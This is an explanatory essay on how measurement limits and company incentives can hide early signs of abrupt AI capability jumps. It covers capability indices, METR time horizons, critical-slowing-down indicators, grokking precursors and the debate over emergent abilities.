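# How Institutional Incentives Hide Signs of Abrupt Change in AI Capabilities

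## What an abrupt change is and how a warning of it can be lost

An abrupt change in AI capabilities is a rise in what AI systems can do that clearly exceeds what earlier progress would have led people to expect. Developers and outside testers track capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that many models attempt, and scores usually climb fairly steadily from one model to the next. A break in this trend matters because precautions such as tighter security around a model's files, limits on who may use it, and new laws take months or years to put in place. Early signs of a break would give people some of that time, provided the signs reach someone who can act on them. The company that trains the model usually sees the signs first, and it has commercial reasons to care who else sees them.

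Some companies have written such a change into their own rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about what it will do as its models grow more capable. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), summarised one of the policy's thresholds in November 2026 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). According to her summary, Anthropic crosses the threshold when overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the automation of that research plausibly explains the speed-up. Applying a rule like this requires some idea of what kind of change it describes and on what scale "twice" is measured.

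### Jumps, changes of pace and thresholds

Suppose a company tests its best model every quarter, and the score has risen 2 points each time. From the fourth quarter on, several things might happen.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 114 | 116 | 118 | 120 |
| Change of pace | 100 | 102 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 120 |
| Steady growth | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 |
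| Steady growth, pass mark at 107 | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |

A level jump is a sudden rise in measured capability above the earlier trend, after which the old pace resumes. Here the score gains 10 points at once and then returns to gaining 2 a quarter. A change of pace is a lasting change in how fast measured capability rises, here from 2 points a quarter to 4. Both series stand at 120 in quarter 7, so someone who looked only at quarters 3 and 7 could not tell which had happened. The jump is much easier to notice when it happens, because the change of pace begins with a score just 2 points above trend, which ordinary test error could produce. From quarter 8 onward, though, the change of pace gives the higher score.

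In the last row, the growth rate hasn't changed. Capability has risen smoothly past a fixed threshold, which looks sudden to anyone who sees only "fail" and "pass". The choice of metric can create or remove this appearance. Crossing the threshold may still matter a great deal, since a model that can just manage a dangerous task differs in practice from one that just can't.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies progress, described two historical cases of this kind in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete for the record until they could fly some 1,600 miles. Grace estimated that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had been able to fly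 that far, it would have beaten the trend in ship speeds by only about six years. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. Anyone following rocket speeds could have forecast that, because an unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. So people who measure the underlying quantity can have plenty of warning before a threshold is crossed.

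Real cases often mix these kinds of change. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined four measures of AI progress. For three of them, the best fit was a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. Both the jump and the steeper trend arrived with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

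### Sizing a jump in years

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. Now it reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. By the same arithmetic, the level jump in the table delivers five quarters of progress in one quarter, so its discontinuity is four quarters, or one year.

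The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the past rate, large if it equals at least 100, and robust if the new point clearly departs from a well-formed past trend. Across 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, it found that ten events had produced 14 large robust discontinuities. Nuclear weapons were a jump of roughly 7,000 years. The average rate was 0.001 per trend per year, or one in a thousand years of a given trend. This is something like an upper bound, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The two AI cases were chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that drew wide attention to deep learning, and neither qualified even as moderate. The tally excludes first steps from zero, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*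 treats separately because every new invention takes one.

This rarity is less reassuring about AI than it might seem, because cut-offs of ten and a hundred years of progress suit ships and bridges better than AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many models on one scale and found that the best were improving by about 0.55 units a year, while the top ten lay within about 0.2 units of one another. A jump worth a single year of progress would have put its maker well ahead of every rival, but AI Impacts would not have counted it.

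The measure also depends on which curve is used to extend the past trend. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it, came roughly 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. It came 11 to 13 years early if they were following a hyperbola, which fits the warship data better.

### The capability index

Models outgrow single benchmarks within months or years, so Epoch AI joins many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. At its core is a two-parameter model of the chance of a correct answer:

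P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of a(θ − b), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Here θ (theta) is the ability of the model taking the test, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. That chance is 50% when θ equals b, 73% when a(θ − b) is 1, and 88% when it is 2.

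The ECI applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so the left-hand side becomes an expected score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only within a narrow range of the index.

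A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. Because the models overlap on some benchmarks, it can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The first version, by Ho and colleagues, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues also acknowledged that no single number really captures what a model can do. Claude models, for instance, scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than it predicted on one that involves images.

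### The time horizon

METR's yardstick replaces the abstract unit with human working time. In the original version, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, skilled professionals attempted software and research tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts: if one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, it counts as a one-hour task. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and each try counted as a success or a failure. Finally the researchers fitted a curve for each model:

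P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the slope, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula has the same form as the index's, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty, but difficulty here comes from timing people, whereas the index infers it from AI scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Both figures refer to human task times, and the method ignores how long the model itself works.

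Human time is an imprecise unit because it depends on who does the task. On a handful of tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Long tasks are also scarce. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. That was too few to measure the strongest models precisely. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by the METR staff behind that November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

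### The objection about scales

Gregory Lewis (August 2026) argued in *General capability* that subtracting one model's score from another's on either measure gives a difference with no fixed meaning. Celsius is an interval scale, meaning that each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. According to Lewis, no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. A higher score suggests a more capable model, but equal increases in score may represent very unequal increases in capability.

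The ECI and the time horizon illustrate this. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched. At that rate, if a developer's models start with a horizon of one hour and gain ten points a year, their horizon will be 4, 16 and 64 hours after one, two and three years. This progress is a straight line when plotted on the index, but it curves steeply upward when plotted in hours, with yearly gains of 3, 12 and 48. Lewis gave an example from METR's data, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. That single version update added more minutes than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, though it was only about 1.3 doublings.

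Epoch AI's FAQ describes the index's scale as linear, so that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope indicates faster progress. Lewis replied that those intervals depend on the choice of a logistic curve. Under that curve's formula, moving from 50% to 73% counts as much as moving from 73% to 88%, and other S-shaped curves fit the data about as well. Lewis conceded that using a different curve makes little difference overall.

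The bigger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. According to Lewis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. They also lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the change of tests. METR's suite has a similar change between tasks of under a minute and longer ones, so the index and METR's suite may share a distortion where they seem to corroborate each other. This is a suspicion, and Lewis called the evidence for it "far from conclusive". The index may have correctly allowed for the sharper benchmarks.

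A firmer result comes from two Berkeley statisticians. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that the relation is close to linear except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, and a developer making steady progress would appear to jump suddenly from about 2 minutes to 30. Recent models have horizons of many hours, so this flat stretch distorts the history of the trend more than its latest points.

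### Claims that survive

Some statements, such as how models rank, stay true however a scale is stretched or compressed, as long as higher scores stay higher. For example, Opus 4.6 outperforms its predecessors on METR's tasks even if nobody can say by how much.

Redrawing the scale also doesn't change the date on which scores cross a threshold. In the table, steady growth passes 107 in quarter 5. On a new scale, the threshold has a different value, but so do the scores, and they still cross it in quarter 5. The date on which a model first completes a named task stays the same too.

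Surprise can also be measured against a forecast made beforehand, which requires no unit of capability. For example, an event is surprising if it happens next month after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of next year. AI Impacts' count in years comes close to this, but it lets an analyst choose the curve afterwards, as with the *Great Eastern*. Publishing a forecast beforehand removes that choice. In a recent case, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, had put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the latest acceleration due to AI "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all of them now thought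 2027 likely.

Their revision is stated in dates, which the objection doesn't affect. But it was prompted by an estimate of how fast progress had become at Anthropic, and the objection casts doubt on claims about pace. Anthropic's "twice as fast" has the same weakness, because the ratio of two slopes changes when the scale does. A company can limit this problem by fixing the index, the tests and the calculation in advance. It can then date when the measured pace crosses the threshold, whatever a doubling may mean for capability in general.

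### How a warning travels, and the four losses

Suppose a real change has begun during a training run. Someone at the company has to test the model on tasks hard enough to reveal the change, with enough elicitation (the prompting, tooling and tuning that bring out what a model can do). The testers then write an internal report, managers decide what to do about it, and the company chooses what to disclose to the public. Outside researchers, officials and investors have to judge what they receive before anyone beyond the company can respond.

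A warning can fail along this path through any of four losses: no signal exists, nobody measures it, those who see it do not pass it on, or those who receive it do not believe it. One loss can lead to another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Readers therefore got the conclusions without most of the supporting evidence, which makes the conclusions easier to doubt.

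Incentives can cause the last three losses. A company that would rather not know can postpone a test, a manager can soften a report, and an audience that would lose something by believing a warning can find reasons to doubt it. Incentives cannot cause the absence of a signal, because whether training shows any sign before its results change depends on the training process. Better reporting rules therefore cannot help when there was nothing to report. To outsiders, a missing signal and a lost one look the same, because no warning reaches them in either case. Developers can sometimes tell the two apart afterwards by running a better test on copies of the model saved during training. If the older copies already show a gradual rise in scores, a signal existed and nobody measured it.

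The losses at each stage compound. If a signal exists in 8 cases out of 10, and measuring it, passing it on and believing it each succeed 8 times out of 10, the warning gets through in about 4 cases out of 10. Perfect testing, candour and trust would raise that only to 8, because the other 2 cases have no signal to detect.

### False alarms and misses

A warning can also be a false alarm, given when no change is coming. A miss is a change that comes without a warning, and any of the four losses ends in one. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. With the scores in the table, an analyst who gives a warning at any quarterly gain above 3 points would catch the jump and the change of pace in quarter 4, but would also raise a false alarm in every ordinary quarter in which chance added 2 points to the score. A threshold of 6 points would prevent those false alarms but miss the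 change of pace.

A warning signal is an observation that becomes more likely when an abrupt change is near or under way. Because abrupt changes are rare, even a strong signal can mislead most of the time. For example, a change might begin in one quarter out of 50, and a monitor might raise the alarm in 80% of those quarters and in 5% of the rest. Over 1,000 quarters, the monitor would catch 16 of the 20 changes, miss 4, and raise 49 false alarms. About three in four alarms would be false, even though an alarm is 16 times as likely in a quarter when a change begins.

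## Whether abrupt changes give advance notice: critical slowing down

Whether an abrupt change gives any sign beforehand depends on the process that produces it. Some lakes, climates and lasers recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point, the threshold beyond which they shift to a different state. This pattern, called critical slowing down, appeals to forecasters because they can look for it without knowing where the threshold is. If AI progress worked the same way, ordinary fluctuations in test scores would give advance notice of a jump.

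### Why recovery slows

Imagine a marble in a bowl on a shaking table. In a steep bowl it rolls back to the bottom soon after each shake. Near a tipping point the bowl flattens, so the marble strays further and takes longer to return. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, uses the standard equation for such a system:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the distance from rest, λ (lambda) is the rate at which the system returns to rest, σ (sigma) is the size of the noise, and dW is a fresh random push at every instant. Without noise, a displacement would shrink as exp(−λt), halving every 0.69/λ units of time.

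With noise the marble never settles, but its variance (the average squared distance from rest) does. The pull towards rest removes variance at a rate of 2λ times the current amount, while the noise adds σ² per unit of time. These balance when

variance = σ²/(2λ)

Now take two readings a time Δt apart. By the second reading, a share exp(−λΔt) of the first displacement remains, and the noise that has arrived since then has nothing to do with the first reading. The correlation between successive readings, or lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore

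correlation = exp(−λΔt)

With σ and Δt both set to 1, the formulas give these values:

| Return rate λ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.82 |

As λ falls from 1 to 0.2, the variance rises fivefold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.82. An analyst needs both statistics because noisier surroundings also raise the variance. Doubling σ quadruples the variance but leaves the correlation unchanged. Financial markets seem closer to this second case, since *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found rising variability around crashes but no slowing.

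### From readings to a warning

In 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed watching variance and lag-1 autocorrelation for signs of an approaching transition, as *Learning from the past* (2024) recounts. Analysts usually remove the trend first, because neighbouring readings in a steadily climbing series resemble each other even if recovery hasn't slowed. They then slide a window along the series, say over readings 1 to 50, then 2 to 51, and compute both statistics at each position.

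Analysts then test whether the values rise from window to window, often using Kendall's tau. Across all pairs of windows, tau is the share in which the later window has the higher value minus the share in which it has the lower one. Tau is 1 for a steady rise and about 0 for a series with no trend. But neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings, so tau can be far from 0 by chance. Analysts therefore repeat the calculation on surrogates, artificial series that fluctuate in a similar way without approaching any threshold, and count how often these produce a tau as high.

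A longer window of data gives less noisy estimates but takes more time to fill. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* works through this trade-off for a system of ocean currents. With a 50-year window, a rise in variance becomes detectable only once the currents are part of the way to the threshold. At that point, detecting a rise in autocorrelation would take about 75 years of data. Nearer the threshold, random fluctuations would, on average, make the currents collapse before the window had filled.

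### The successes

Scheffer and colleagues pointed to ancient climate records in which fluctuations had slowed before abrupt shifts. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues, 2022) reports that laboratory and field experiments have since added cases where at least one indicator changed significantly beforehand. The paper, which Scheffer co-wrote, still describes the overall record as mixed.

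A laser is one of the cleanest later cases, because physicists could disturb it and time its recovery directly. In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) briefly changed how much light a laser's cavity lost. With changes lasting 2.5 microseconds, the laser's response lasted longer as the pump power rose towards the level at which the laser switches on, and it peaked at 98% of that level. Changes lasting 1 microsecond located the threshold more accurately but gave no warning while the laser was still off.

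An earlier experiment failed because it disturbed the pump. Below the threshold, disturbing the pump affects only a part of the laser that recovers at the same speed no matter how close the laser is to the threshold. A monitor therefore has to measure the quantity that is losing stability, which may not be the easiest one to measure.

The warning also vanished when conditions changed quickly. When the physicists raised the pump power steadily through the threshold, recovery was slowest after the power had passed it. Their theory predicted that recovery time would peak 1.6% past the threshold at the lowest speed they plotted, 3.2% past it at twice that speed and 6.4% past it at four times that speed. The measurements only partly matched these figures, but at higher speeds the peak did come after the threshold, too late to serve as a warning.

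### Transitions without slowing

Epileptic seizures once looked like a natural application of critical slowing down. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures. They compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, then shuffled the intervals between seizures 19 times to test whether the real seizure times gave a stronger result than every shuffle.

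About one in seven of the 1,647 recording sites passed, and at most of those the statistics indicated faster recovery before a seizure. Only two or three patients showed slowing, at 1–2% of their sites. Both statistics also varied with the daily cycle of sleep and waking, by much more than they varied over a few hours.

One possible reason is that seizures don't begin with a flattening bowl. A marble can leave a bowl that hasn't changed shape if a random shake throws it over the rim, or if someone moves the bowl faster than the marble can follow. Researchers call these noise-induced and rate-induced tipping, and *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) says the classical indicators may fail for both.

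In other systems the bowl gets narrower. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, showed that λ quadruples when a bowl keeps its height but shrinks to half its width. The marble then escapes in a quarter of the time on average, because the rim is closer. But if λ starts at 1, the variance also drops to a quarter and the correlation falls from 0.37 to 0.02, which looks like growing stability. In 5,000 simulations of an animal population losing its territory, both statistics fell by more than half, and every population collapsed.

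Noise can cause false alarms too. *Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) simulated six systems 300 times with an approaching transition and 300 times without one, but temporarily increased the noise in the runs with no transition. In most of the systems, variance distinguished the two groups no better than chance.

Historical tests can hide this weakness. Dylewsky and colleagues explain that researchers usually calibrate indicators on systems picked because they are prone to collapse, which can inflate the rate of false alarms. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings call this error the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom mistake of treating the chance of the evidence given innocence as the chance of innocence given the evidence. Suppose an indicator rose before 80 of 100 known collapses. We still wouldn't know how often it rises when no collapse follows.

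Some of those 100 collapses may also have happened by chance. A marble usually needs a run of pushes in the same direction to escape a bowl whose shape hasn't changed, so its last readings show a wide, slow swing. A researcher who examines only the escapes will find apparent slowing even where the bowl never flattened. A fair test therefore needs many records in which no collapse occurred.

Machine learning has improved the detectors but hasn't solved the underlying problem. Dylewsky and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated magnets and tested it on abrupt shifts in four climate models. Its scores ranged from below 50% to 90%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. The researchers thought many of the shifts probably had no slowing for any method to find.

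### AI progress as a whole

The method fails for the field of AI as a whole because its first assumption is that there is a resting level, and capability scores have none. An analyst can subtract the trend and study what is left, but when one model scores 3 points above the trend, nothing pulls the next one back down, and rivals copy whatever worked. Developers also have little reason to release a model that does worse than its predecessor, so the public record contains few of the downward swings that the formulas assume.

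There are also too few readings to estimate the correlation precisely. For a correlation r estimated from n readings, the standard error is roughly √((1 − r²)/n). With 20 model releases and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is √(0.64/20), or about 0.18. The 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.95, which includes both the healthy 0.37 and the alarming 0.82 from the table.

A warning also requires a rise in the correlation between consecutive releases, so the analyst needs at least two estimates. Suppose the true correlation is 0.37 for the first ten releases and 0.82 for the last ten, meaning that recovery has slowed to a fifth of its old rate. The standard error of the 0.45 difference is about 0.35, so chance could easily produce a difference that large. Estimating a correlation of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05 would take 256 releases, or 21 years at one a month.

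Release timing can also distort the correlation, which depends on the gap between readings. If developers start releasing models twice as often, Δt halves and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.61, although λ hasn't changed. Dylewsky and colleagues give the general condition that the record must be long compared with the timescale on which the system changes, and that timescale must be long compared with the interval between readings. Nobody knows how fast AI progress would recover from a disturbance, or whether the idea of recovery applies to it.

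Computing power, training methods and benchmarks all change within a few releases, and the sharper benchmarks that Lewis described would by themselves make scores swing more. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 looks more like an external change than a gradual loss of stability. Even if there were a threshold, developers might be approaching it so fast that any slowing would appear too late to warn of it, as in the laser. So the absence of slowing in an index of model releases doesn't mean that an abrupt change is unlikely. Change-point tests at least don't need a resting state, though they look for a break that has already begun.

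### Inside a single training run

A training run provides much better data. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many thousands of small steps. The developer can record the network's error at every step and save a copy, called a checkpoint, as often as storage allows. With 1,000 readings instead of 20, the standard error on a correlation of 0.6 falls from 0.18 to about 0.025. A developer could also imitate the laser experiment by slightly changing a checkpoint's weights and counting the training steps until its error recovers. The noise in training varies with settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), so an analyst would have to allow for any change in those settings.

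Whether slowing should precede sudden learning depends on what kind of transition it is, and theorists disagree about that. Much of the debate concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and, long afterwards, abruptly learns to get unseen examples right. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats grokking as an escape driven by noise, like a marble being shaken out of a bowl whose shape stays the same, in which case there may be no slowing to detect. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists several rival accounts, including one that denies grokking is a phase transition.

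Slowing in the strict sense can occur in neural networks. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) predicted that recovery time grows without limit as the strength of regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler solutions, nears a critical value, and checked this against measured recovery times. But the experimenter chooses the strength of the penalty, so the result doesn't imply that an ordinary training run drifts slowly towards such a threshold.

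In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) report critical slowing down near training step 100 of a small language model. The model is from Pythia, an open family with checkpoints saved throughout training. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, and had it write 10,000 texts at each setting. They then labelled every word by its part of speech and measured how far into a text the frequency of proper nouns settles. "Time" in their analysis therefore means position in the text.

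The model repeats itself at low temperatures and writes gibberish at high ones. The frequency takes longest to settle near the boundary between the two, at a temperature of about 1, and this delay is the slowing. It is absent at the start of training, emerges around step 100, is visible by step 512 and is still present in the finished model, after 143,000 steps. The slowing therefore appears at the same time as the change in the model's writing, but a warning would have to come before it. The slowing also describes how a fixed model writes, not how training recovers after a disturbance.

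"Critical" can also describe a lasting property of good networks, which does not indicate whether a jump is near. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) found that among 80 image-recognition networks, the more accurate ones tended to be closer to a critical point.

### Early signs of sudden learning

Researchers have had more success with signals designed for neural networks, though these aren't rises in variance or autocorrelation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why these signals are needed. It compared ten Pythia runs at each of five model sizes, with different random starting points. The same ability appeared abruptly at very different steps, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. A forecast for one run therefore has to use information from that run, which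 extrapolation from smaller models doesn't provide.

One candidate warning signal is how much the order of training examples affects the network. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, updated copies of a network on two batches of examples in both possible orders and measured how far apart the copies ended up. This gap rose sharply before grokking in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked. In slow runs it rose when 90–97% of the time to grokking still lay ahead, which leaves time to act but gives little indication of when grokking will happen. A companion paper on arithmetic tasks, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), reports a more serious limitation. The size of the gap distinguished tasks that grokked from those that didn't, but only in retrospect.

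*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tracked how many dimensions a network effectively uses to represent a task. The number collapses early in training and then recovers, and for hard tasks the collapse always came before the network could do the task. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between the two was about 49,000 training steps for a logic test. Easy tasks showed no gap because the networks learned them during the collapse.

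That perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. In Billa's small networks, the collapse came within roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task, while hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so the collapse was almost bound to come first. The networks also eventually learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and network size, which left almost no cases where a false alarm could have shown up.

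Howe (2026) addressed false alarms in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe tried to forecast induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. A network first develops a simpler component that looks back at the previous token (a word or piece of a word), and Howe used this component as the precursor. In 30 small networks with identical settings but different random starts, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor gave a median of 975 steps' notice, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the change was already under way.

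Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The precursor raised no false alarms in these networks. In a second artificial language, where looking back one token was useful in itself, it raised false alarms in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Also requiring some early improvement in copying at the same moment removed all ten false alarms.

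The rule's numbers were then fixed, and 19 of 20 new networks learned induction within the interval it predicted. But halving the learning rate made the gap between precursor and induction 2.27 times as long. The proportion stayed roughly constant, with the precursor appearing about 84% of the way to induction, so a precursor at step 5,000 would point to induction near step 5,950. A rule based on this proportion passed a further test on five new networks.

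Outsiders could rarely use such a signal on published models. After step 512, Pythia's checkpoints come only every 1,000 steps, so a lead of 975 steps could fall entirely between two of them. Developers can save checkpoints more often, but Howe's method still requires a known precursor, and most capabilities that worry people have no known precursor. Companies also train a frontier model only once, without comparison runs in which the capability cannot form, and they keep changing their training methods. In Howe's grokking experiments, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning under familiar conditions, but that lead collapsed when the training method changed.

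## Capabilities that forecasters and evaluators missed

Outsiders can't search a training run for early signs of new abilities, so they forecast the next model's performance from the scores of earlier ones. In 2022 researchers began to argue over whether this method can predict abilities that no earlier model has shown.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, until the version with 13 billion parameters (weights) did far better. The researchers listed dozens of such cases and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

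Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other asks only whether the model rated the right option as the most probable. If a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

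exact-match score = p^L

For a task of 30 steps this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps right on average | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

On a task with 30 independent steps, raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the exact-match score from 4% to 74%, although the average answer gains fewer than three correct steps. A model with low enough per-step accuracy would usually score zero on a 200-question test and appear to lack the ability completely. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted GPT-3's wrong digits instead of its wrong answers, its arithmetic performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

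In cases like these, a better test can find the signal. But someone who needs all 30 steps right still gets a tool that suddenly starts to work. Smooth progress is also of limited help to forecasters, because small errors in forecasting p, the chance of getting each step right, grow with the number of steps. A forecaster who expects 0.97 per step when the next model reaches 0.99 will predict a score of 40% instead of 74%. Wei and colleagues had already met a version of this problem on six tasks. Small models assigned rising probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance, but the researchers couldn't tell from this when the scores would rise sharply.

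Some abilities appear suddenly even when the scoring gives partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer and still found sudden improvements on two standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) related abilities to pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Some abilities appeared only once this loss fell below a certain level, whether or not the scoring gave partial credit.

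*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty of predicting capabilities to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises from 2% to 4%, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 1% to 5%. Its score on the question drops from 1 to 0 because the wrong option is now more likely. On one science benchmark, the probability of the right answer closely tracked training computation (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the team measured that probability relative to the other options, this held for only 40%. The Brier score, which gives partial credit and had made some jumps disappear in Schaeffer's 2023 paper, did not restore the correlation.

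The earlier paper was right about many of the jumps, but its remedy doesn't make scores predictable in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others.

### Forecasting from weaker models

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast take-offs using only models that still scored at chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at an earlier stage than models that get only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves the take-off earlier still. The researchers fine-tuned many checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted the curve

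E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

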